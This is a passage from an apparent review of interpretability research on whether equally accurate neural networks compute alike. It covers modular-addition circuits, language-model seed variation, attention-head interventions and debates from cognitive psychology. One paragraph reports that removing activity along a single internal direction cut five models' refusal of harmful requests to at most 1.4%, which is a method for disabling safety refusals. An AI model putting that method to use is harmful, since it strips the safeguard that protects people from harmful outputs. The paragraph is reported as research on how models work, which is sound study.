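*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input. This part of their account of the mechanism therefore rests on an input–output test of one layer, which shows what the layer computes but not how it does so.

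### Why one circle is not enough

The two formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. With k = 1, they give the correct answer these logits:

| Difference between a and b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.03 |

The extra factor is the same for all 59 possible answers. It is never zero, because 59 is odd, so no two points on the circle are exactly opposite. In exact arithmetic, both formulas therefore choose the right answer for every pair, even with a single frequency.

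However, the margins in both Clock and Pizza are tiny. In Clock, the nearest wrong answer has a logit of 0.994, which is 0.006 below the correct one. In Pizza, the gap is about 0.00015 when the two inputs differ by 29. Small errors in the trained weights would easily change the answer.

Trained networks avoid this by using several frequencies and adding their logits. Model A's three main circles have k = 3, 17 and 44. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a wrong answer rarely scores well on all three. With these frequencies, Clock gives the correct answer a total logit of 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94, a gap of 1.06 compared with 0.006 for a single frequency.

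Using several circles also helps Pizza, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on all the others. The table gives the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| for each circle at the differences a−b where one circle's factor is smallest.

| Difference between a and b | k = 3 | k = 17 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

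Whatever the difference, at least one of the three factors is above 0.43.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the trained networks. With one circle left, Model A was correct on 32.8% of the pairs and failed completely at certain differences. With the first three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. Model B was fully accurate with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

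Model A also had three fainter circles, each paired with one of the main ones. A fainter circle adds −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logit for c, where w is the frequency of the main circle it is paired with. With k = 1, this adds almost 1 to the correct logit when a and b differ by 29, where the main circle adds only 0.03. The fainter circles were more useful early in training and contributed little by the end.

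### Answers and logits as evidence

A tester who records only the answers cannot tell the two networks apart, even after trying every input, but their logits differ on the same 3,481 pairs. This counts as a behavioural difference only if the logits are part of the output, just as the two-unit rotations P and Q differed only if the output included odd steps.

Zhong and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. The first, distance irrelevance, needs only the logits of the correct answers. Write L(a, b) for the correct answer's logit. Then

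q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L(a, a+d) across all a) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs).

If the correct logit depends only on the difference d between the two numbers, as in the Pizza formula, q is 0. If the difference has no effect, q is close to 1. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two names, but all the measurements make Model A the Pizza network.)

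A high q is weaker evidence for Clock than a low q is for Pizza. An ideal Clock network gives every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero and q is undefined. A real network's q therefore depends on imperfections that the Clock formula does not describe. With only one circle left, Model B's correct logits unexpectedly varied with a + b, and Zhong and colleagues could only conjecture why.

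The second measure, gradient symmetricity, requires access to the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents its inputs. It is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which describe how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In the Pizza algorithm, the network first adds the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. In the Clock formula, the cosine for one circle is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random combinations of a, b and c, and obtained 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A is almost exactly symmetric, while Model B falls between the Pizza value of 1 and the Clock average of zero.

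The overall fit of the formulas is less informative. When single circles were isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's logits. The extra factor in the Pizza formula averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so the expected share is (2/π)²/½ = 8/π², or 81%. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula could easily mistake a Pizza network for an imperfect Clock network.

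Logits do not determine the mechanism either. A network could run the Clock algorithm and then multiply every logit by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which would give exactly the Pizza logits. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza largely by its logit pattern rather than by the circuit that produces it. They justify this by proving that any symmetric weighted sum of the two inputs' coordinates contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2), so a network gets the pattern as soon as it adds the two points. But if the pattern defines the algorithm, identifying the algorithm from logits succeeds partly by definition. The gradients and the experiments with isolated circles are better evidence that Model A actually uses the Pizza mechanism.

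### Which algorithm does a network learn?

To find out what determines whether a network learns Pizza or Clock, Zhong and colleagues varied the amount of attention continuously from constant to ordinary. Networks with little attention mostly learned Pizza and those with more mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher level of attention. The architecture makes one algorithm more likely but does not guarantee it. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a wide network with fully ordinary attention that had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, both typical of Pizza.

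Many networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single abstract algorithm, which approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor, then a number's remainders when divided by each of them determine its remainder when divided by the modulus. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder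 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up in this way, but each circle can still narrow the answer down approximately. On the circle with k = 17, neighbouring points represent numbers that differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves remainder 1. If the correct answer is 0, the highest logits on this circle go to 0 and its neighbours 45, 52, 7 and 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. On the circle with k = 3, neighbours differ by 20, so the approximate coset is 0, 19, 39, 20 and 40. Only 0 is in both groups. Networks add the logits from the circles, which has a similar effect to intersecting the groups, since only the correct answer scores highly on every circle.

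They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random for modulus n and adds their cosines. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight when n = 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, in both constant-attention and ordinary-attention transformers. They also replaced the inputs to first-layer units with fitted waves of the form

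cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants called phases, and many networks remained fully accurate.

This evidence supports a common description, but different circuits could fit it. McCracken and colleagues compare the description to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a set of connected points that a programmer can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out the abstract algorithm. On this reading, the abstract algorithm describes how a network combines several frequencies, while Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza circuits describe how it handles each one. The abstract description still rules out some mechanisms, such as a stored table of all 3,481 answers.

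A follow-up with overlapping authors makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that even the circuits are essentially the same. When a unit has equal phases for the two inputs, the wave above becomes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ),

which is twice the coordinate of Pizza's midpoint in one direction. A group of such units therefore represents the disc on which the Pizza algorithm works. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found that phases were nearly equal in most units under both kinds of attention. They also examined one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the disc in both. They conclude that the pure Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

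Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, developed a different structure. Their units had unequal phases, and the activity for each frequency formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that preserves both angles. Adding the two points flattens the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard all four architectures as computing the same map from a torus to a circle by different intermediate steps.

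Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own measurements do not entirely rule out the older view. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separated networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention, but the two groups still differed statistically. The comparison used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. For distance irrelevance, the discrepancy between the two groups was 0.21, far below the 1.23 between constant-attention networks and those that received the embeddings side by side. For gradient symmetricity, the figures were 0.78 and 1.35, so the two kinds of attention were much less alike on this measure. Some first-layer units under ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum, as Clock requires. This suggests that trained networks can mix the two methods, with Clock's multiplication contributing less than Zhong and colleagues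 thought.

Later papers have not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that several algorithms exist and McCracken and colleagues with unifying them. Sager and colleagues still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and ruled out Pizza partly because distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. This result is good evidence against Pizza, but it doesn't distinguish Clock from the torus, because their networks received the two numbers side by side and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high values in all such networks.

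### How many mechanisms are there?

The answer depends on which differences count. All accurate networks give the same answer for every pair, and McCracken and colleagues would assign them a single abstract algorithm. Classifying networks by the shape of their first-layer activity gives at least two mechanisms, the disc and the torus. If different sets of frequencies also count as different mechanisms, a network with three frequencies could have any of 3,654, since frequencies k and 59 − k give the same cosines and so only 29 are distinct. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts, so changing only the seed can change them.

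A network with three circles could also be described as having either one mechanism or three. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a single label for such a network suggests one self-contained mechanism when there are several interacting ones. Removing circles from Model A supports both descriptions, because each circle computes something recognisable by itself but gets most pairs wrong.

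A tester can settle some of these counts from the logits. In the ideal Clock formula, the 59 logits for a single pair are a sum of cosines, so standard Fourier analysis can recover the frequencies from them, which is impossible from the answers alone. Other differences are hard to see even in the logits. Sager and colleagues changed how training distributes its adjustments among the units of a layer, and obtained networks that spread the same algorithm over the equivalent of 154 or 254 of the layer's 256 units. The logits of networks trained under different rules had correlations of 0.43 to 0.47, about the same as the 0.45 between networks trained under one rule from different seeds. A tester comparing logits this way would not notice that one network used over 60% more units than the other. Deleting units at random exposed the difference, because the networks that spread the computation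 more widely kept their accuracy better.

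## Do language models that perform alike compute alike?

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a logit for every possible next token. A tester can try all 3,481 pairs in modular addition but not every possible text, so two language models with equal scores have agreed on only a tiny sample of their possible inputs. Some studies compare such models by their outputs, and others by their representations, which are the lists of numbers inside them. Neither comparison shows which internal states the output depends on. Finding that out requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state or component to see its effect.

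### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test of 9,815 examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and they largely made the same mistakes. Every model got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

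A model can do well on that test by assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On examples like this one, the accuracy of the 100 models ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

A model that always used the shortcut would score 0%, and one with a reliable grasp of grammar would score far more than 66.2%, so the scores alone don't show whether the models had two mechanisms or one that relied on the shortcut to varying degrees. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes further evidence that Juneja and colleagues found in the weights. They grouped the models by whether one could move between their weights without passing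 through a region of high error, and this gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on these harder examples. Renumbering the units can also create a region of high error between two networks, but that explanation is unlikely here because all 100 models started from the same BERT. The result supports a division into two groups, though it doesn't show how either group processes a sentence.

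D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same average error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which one it returns.

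D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. One network that diagnosed skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predict the diagnosis in the training images, so training on those images favours using them, and all networks trained this way should fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When the procedure is underspecified, the failures vary with the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

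Underspecification in this sense concerns behaviour, because f is a function from inputs to outputs. If we judge the Clock and Pizza networks by their answers alone, they are the same f, and a procedure that returned only those two would not be underspecified. When models trained from different seeds fail in different ways, their input–output maps differ, so something inside them differs too. But that difference may be as small as a shifted threshold within a single mechanism.

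Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed such differences through training. They used models of 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights and offsets) from the Pythia family, with five seeds for each size. For every context s, they compared the probabilities that two models gave to the next token:

d(s) = Σ p(x|s) ln[p(x|s)/p′(x|s)],

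where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, when they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use the context. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models ended training further apart than they had started.

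Two models' predictions can move apart while both models get better at predicting text, if they learn different things first. Suppose there are two contexts, each with two possible next words, one with a probability of 0.9. Both models start by giving every word 0.5. One then learns the right probabilities for the first context and the other for the second. Each model's average error, measured as cross-entropy, falls from 0.69 to 0.51, but the divergence between the models rises from 0 to 0.44. If each later learns the other context too, the divergence returns to 0. A perfect fit to the data would make all models behave identically, so the better language models become, the less we can learn about their internal differences from their outputs on ordinary text.

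### Moving an answer from one prompt to another

He and colleagues, who built the recurrent loop and the chain with matching outputs, also used interchange interventions to compare trained networks. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, the base and the donor, that require different answers. The experimenter runs the network on both, then runs it on the base again, replacing the activity of some components with their activity from the donor run. If the network now gives the donor's answer, those components carried the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

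He and colleagues first applied this to 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Suppose the base begins with 100 and the donor with 110, and both continue with 010. The correct final answer is "even" for the base, which contains two 1s, and "odd" for the donor, which contains three. The experimenter stops both runs after three digits, copies the activity of some units from the donor run into the base run, and lets the network read the last three digits. The intervention succeeds if the network answers "odd".

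For a set S of components, let μ(S) be the share of interventions that succeed. The circuit size is

M(τ) = the smallest number of components in any set S with μ(S) > τ,

where τ is a threshold the experimenter chooses. All 30 networks answered correctly on all 64 sequences of six digits. With τ = 0.9, ten of them needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

The language models had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. In the donor sentence, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is John. The components were attention heads, which weight each earlier token and pass information from those tokens to the current position. He et al. replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token, and counted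 an intervention as successful if it raised the logit of the donor's answer above that of the base's answer.

They tested GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads that OpenAI released in 2019, and five models with the same basic design that Stanford researchers trained from different seeds. For each model, they tried each head alone, every pair of heads and every subset of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. The table gives the success rates of the best sets and the number of heads each model needs to reach each of three thresholds.

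| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at τ = 0.45 | At τ = 0.9 | At τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
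| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Are two heads and three heads different mechanisms?

He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate networks implement different circuits, but this depends partly on the threshold. At 0.45, GPT-2 small needs as many heads as four of the five seed models. At 0.95, three of the seed models need two heads and the other two need three, but the success rates of their best pairs of heads range only from 90.5% to 97.5%. Because the threshold falls within that range, a small difference in success rate can change the number of heads a model needs by one.

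During the second half of training, the success rate of the best pair in the model with seed 21 crossed the threshold of τ = 0.95 twice. At successive checkpoints, the rate was 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963. The model's circuit size therefore went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. It would be strange to say that the model's algorithm changed and then changed back.

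The difference between GPT-2 small and the other five models is more robust. At every threshold from 0.48 to 0.90, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the others needs two, and its best pair succeeds only about half as often as theirs. But the five differ from GPT-2 small in more than seed. They come from a different training run by a different group, and they divide the attention scores in each layer by the layer's number, which GPT-2 small does not do. Among the models that differ only in seed, the circuit size at τ = 0.9 is always two.

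Even a robust difference in the number of heads doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithms differ. Suppose a head adds a list of numbers v to the model's internal state. Splitting it into two heads that draw on the same tokens and each add v/2 would leave every output and every step of the algorithm unchanged, but an experimenter might then have to intervene on both heads to change the answer. Conversely, two models could each need two heads but use them for different operations.

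The positions of the heads suggest a possible explanation. The three heads in GPT-2 small, which earlier work had identified as steering later heads away from the repeated name, are in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero. In every seed model, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10, where GPT-2 small has heads that copy the correct name to the output. If the later head in each seed model is also a copying head, the interventions may be acting on a similar computation at a slightly later stage. Checking this would require finding out what each head does.

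He and colleagues also examined larger models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At τ = 0.9 they needed exactly three, two and three heads. Only 100 interventions were enough to establish that some set of three heads suffices in the largest of these models, but it took 331,456 to rule out all of its 165,600 pairs. (The cost of such claims depends on the information distance D* described earlier.)

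The pattern holds at other thresholds, with the models needing two, one and two heads at τ = 0.5 and again three, two and three at τ = 0.95. The middle model needs the fewest heads, so the number doesn't simply rise or fall with model size. Because the models have different numbers of layers and heads, the result doesn't show how much the number would vary between two training runs of one model. It does show that models with nearly perfect accuracy can differ in how many heads carry the answer.

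### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) provide stronger evidence for different algorithms. They trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to report the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100.

Some models learned what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. It relies on the fact that one can combine neighbouring rearrangements before knowing the order they apply to. Each layer doubles the length of the stretch it covers:

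- The first layer combines rearrangements in pairs.
- The second combines the pairs into groups of four.
- After l layers, the state at a given position summarises the last 2ˡ rearrangements.

Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128.

Other models first computed the parity of the order, which is whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to reach it. This requires only counting the odd rearrangements. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity halves the possibilities. These models then computed the rest of the answer by combining rearrangements in growing groups, as in the associative algorithm.

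To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran each model on the result. At a chosen layer, they then restored the original states at all positions up to some point in the sequence. In models of the associative type, the restored stretch had to be exponentially longer in deeper layers to bring back the original answer, as one would expect if each layer doubles the stretch it covers. In models of the parity type, restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers brought back an answer that was correct except for its parity, evidently because the parity had already reached the final position by a separate route. These models also had attention heads that picked out the odd rearrangements, and Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative type.

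Both algorithms appeared even when the training runs differed only in the order of the data. The model family and starting weights also affected which one a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had already learned to predict ordinary text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Models first trained to report only the parity were more likely to learn the parity method.

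The outputs also differed on long sequences, where the parity models kept the parity correct for longer than the order, while in the associative models both became unreliable at the same length. Li and colleagues used this pattern to classify models early in training, but they knew what it meant because they had compared it with the results of their interventions. They also caution that their tests give necessary rather than sufficient evidence for each algorithm, and that the actual mechanisms are probably more complicated.

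### Circuits that persist as models grow

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) present the main causal evidence for convergence in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training, for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a particular computation. For each of four tasks, including the one with Mary and John, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection received values from an altered prompt.

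Heads that copy the correct name appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes, at about 2 billion to 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models learned the task. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits. This suggests that two models can differ by one head and still share an algorithm.

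However, the search may have been biased towards finding agreement. Tigges and colleagues looked for types of heads that earlier work had already described in other models, so they were more likely to miss an unfamiliar way of solving the task. They did find one clear difference, in heads that lower the probability of names that have already occurred. These heads make performance on the task worse in GPT-2 small but improve it in the Pythia models, because there they mostly suppress the wrong name.

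He and colleagues found another shared feature when they studied how models refuse harmful requests. Five models from two families refused between 65% and 91% of such requests. In each model, the researchers identified a direction in the internal state and removed the activity along it, after which the model refused at most 1.4%. The models behave differently, but each depends on a single direction for refusal. The interventions do not show whether the models also recognise harmful requests in the same way.

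How similar two circuits look depends on whether they are compared by whole components, such as attention heads, or by single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits that a model uses for different inputs to the same task. The median reuse from input to input was 88.6% or 78.4% for whole components, depending on the method, but only 3.9% or 4.5% for single neurons. If a model reuses so few of its own neurons across inputs, a lack of matching neurons between two models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

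One model may also use several mechanisms for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests variants of a task separately, such as sentences with three people instead of two. In each of the three models tested, the Mary-and-John task had at least one pair of variants where neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other. Comparing two models on one set of sentences therefore covers only the mechanisms the models use for those sentences.

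### Do larger models share representations?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. The evidence comes from comparing how two models represent the same inputs. One measure finds the ten other inputs whose representations are closest to a given input's in each model, then counts how many the two models have in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with this measure.

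Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making models wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, illustrates the problem. It compares two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs, and equals 1 if the tables match up to a scaling factor. Suppose that the activity of both models is pure random noise, with d units in each and n inputs. The usual estimate of CKA then comes to about

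d/(d + n).

With 1,000 inputs, this score is 0.09 for a pair of models with 100 units and 0.91 for a pair with 10,000. The larger models look far more alike, even though the models in each pair have nothing in common. Random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly equally far apart, so both tables look the same.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations then disappeared. The representations of models that process different kinds of data, such as images and text, still matched to a significant extent in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and overall measures differ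 in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favours a more modest reading of the original hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of their data rather than reality itself.

Comparisons across seeds also give different answers for different parts of a model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies each of 26 designs, the largest with 124 million parameters. They recorded how much each head drew on each earlier token and looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. If A is the table of these amounts for head i in one copy, and B the table for head j in another, the stability of head i is

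S(i) = average over other copies of [max over j of the average cosine between A and B across prompts].

In one eight-layer design, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models varied more from copy to copy in their middle layers. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made the heads of deeper models much more alike across copies but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Comparing scores would therefore not have revealed the difference.

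Stability also fell as prompts became longer, but part of that fall may come from the measure. A head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, so on a prompt of one token every head has the same table and a stability of 1. On longer prompts, heads can differ more.

The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more similar across copies than the heads were. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why copies with different heads produce similar outputs. This is plausible, since different contributions can add up to the same total, but the comparison is rough because they used CKA for the residual stream and cosines for the heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found that maps of the internal structure of four small models with different seeds had the same overall layout, but that one feature developed differently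 in two of them.

Networks with similar representations can use different mechanisms. Both networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed place numbers on circles, but the accounts of how they add those numbers differ. Conversely, the recurrent networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied arranged their activity differently but had similar fixed points. Two language models that place the same sentences close together may therefore still perform different operations on them.

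### What carries over from recurrent networks

Li and colleagues' experiments support the most general finding from recurrent networks, that training on one task can produce different mechanisms that perform equally well. Changing the training conditions changed which mechanism was more common, as in Kurtkaya and colleagues' experiments. Outputs beyond the trained length also helped distinguish the mechanisms, as they did for Turner and colleagues' networks.

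The findings about particular dynamics do not transfer directly to transformers. A transformer passes its internal states through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it doesn't keep running until its state settles at a fixed point or enters a limit cycle. It comes closest to looping when it generates text, because each new token becomes part of its next input.

Huang and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks usually had more similar dynamics. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar trend in language models, but they compared outputs rather than dynamics. Language models have to predict a very wide range of text, and the contravariance principle suggests that such a demanding task should have fewer solutions. The shuffling experiments offer a small test of this idea. Tracking five objects is harder than tracking three, but Li and colleagues found both mechanisms in models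 trained on either version.

For ordinary language tasks, the causal evidence so far suggests that models share an algorithm but differ in which attention heads carry it out. Most of this evidence comes from short sentences with a single correct next word, which even small models can complete. Such tasks may allow fewer different solutions than the tasks people use large models for, such as writing a program or answering an open question.

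## Which behavioural tests best separate rival mechanisms?

Psychologists argued about how much behaviour reveals long before anyone trained a language model. They could rarely intervene inside a working mind, so they chose between theories mostly by varying the stimuli and recording what people did. In the 1970s, they disagreed about whether someone who imagines a chessboard holds something like a picture, with a value for each point in space, or a set of abstract statements about which piece stands where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone cannot decide between these theories.

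### Pictures or statements

Anderson's argument treats a theory of the mind as a representation together with the processes that work on it. A process E turns a stimulus S into an internal state, T changes that state, and D turns the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival representation, and suppose that a function f translates each original state into a rival state and f⁻¹ translates it back. Give the rival theory the processes

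E* = f E, T* = f T f⁻¹, D* = D f⁻¹,

where the operation on the right comes first. Every f⁻¹ cancels an f, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. If each new step also takes as long as the step it replaces, the two theories predict the same response times.

He applied this to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In a statement theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles, along with the letter's orientation, and changes the orientation in steps of the same size. If each step covers 10 degrees, both theories predict 6 steps for a letter tilted by 60 degrees and 12 for one tilted by 120. Both therefore predict slower answers for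 letters further from upright.

The proof requires the rival representation to preserve every distinction the original makes, so a list that left out the angles between lines could not imitate the grid. Anderson also accepted that one theory might be much simpler than its imitator, and that physiological evidence could in principle show which was right. He still thought behavioural experiments were useful, since an experiment that refutes one theory also refutes every theory that makes the same predictions.

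The construction is essentially the change of coordinates that turns one linear network into another with the same behaviour. Tanh networks generally have no such counterparts because all their processes must take the same form, whereas Anderson allowed any process that a computer could carry out. How well behavioural tests can separate rival theories therefore depends on the range of processes the rival theory may use.

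Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and denied that a statement theory deserves equal credibility just because it can account for the data behind picture theories. He also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. His reply is strongest when the theories' processes are already fixed, because Anderson showed only that some statement theory matches any given picture theory, and the one a psychologist has actually proposed may not. Anderson answered that every current theory is wrong somewhere, so changing its processes to fit new data is a normal part of research.

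### What response times and errors add

According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main basis for choosing between programs with the same input–output behaviour. This evidence concerns which inputs need more processing, and it usually comes from response times. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm illustrate this. The greatest common divisor is 1 for both pairs in the table, but the number of steps differs.

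| Numbers | Steps using remainders | Steps using subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 610 and 377 | 13 | 13 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 1 | 999 |

Timing the answers could distinguish the algorithms if every step took about the same time. Anderson's objection applies to that assumption, because the difference in timing could disappear on a machine that subtracted much faster when the numbers were far apart.

In 1966, Saul Sternberg found that the time people took to search a memorised list rose in a straight line with the number of items. Many psychologists took such lines as proof of serial processing, which deals with items one at a time. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) explains that this conclusion was wrong, because a parallel process, which works on all the items at once, can produce the same line if its capacity is limited.

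To see why, suppose the time to finish a single item is exponentially distributed with a mean of 40 milliseconds. In the shared-capacity process below, the items divide a fixed capacity, and when one is finished, its share goes to the others. In the unlimited process, extra items don't slow the others down.

| Items | Process | Average time to finish all | Average time to finish the first |
|---|---|---|---|
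| 2 | Serial | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | Parallel, shared capacity | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | Parallel, unlimited | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | Serial | 160 | 40 |
| 4 | Parallel, shared capacity | 160 | 40 |
| 4 | Parallel, unlimited | 83 | 10 |

The times for finishing all the items rule out only the unlimited process. Townsend recommends a design in which every item on display is a target, so people can answer as soon as they find one. Serial models predict that extra targets won't change how quickly people answer, while all unlimited parallel models and many limited ones predict faster answers. A speed-up is therefore good evidence of parallel processing. Constant times are weaker evidence of serial processing, because the shared-capacity process in the table also takes 40 milliseconds to finish its first item.

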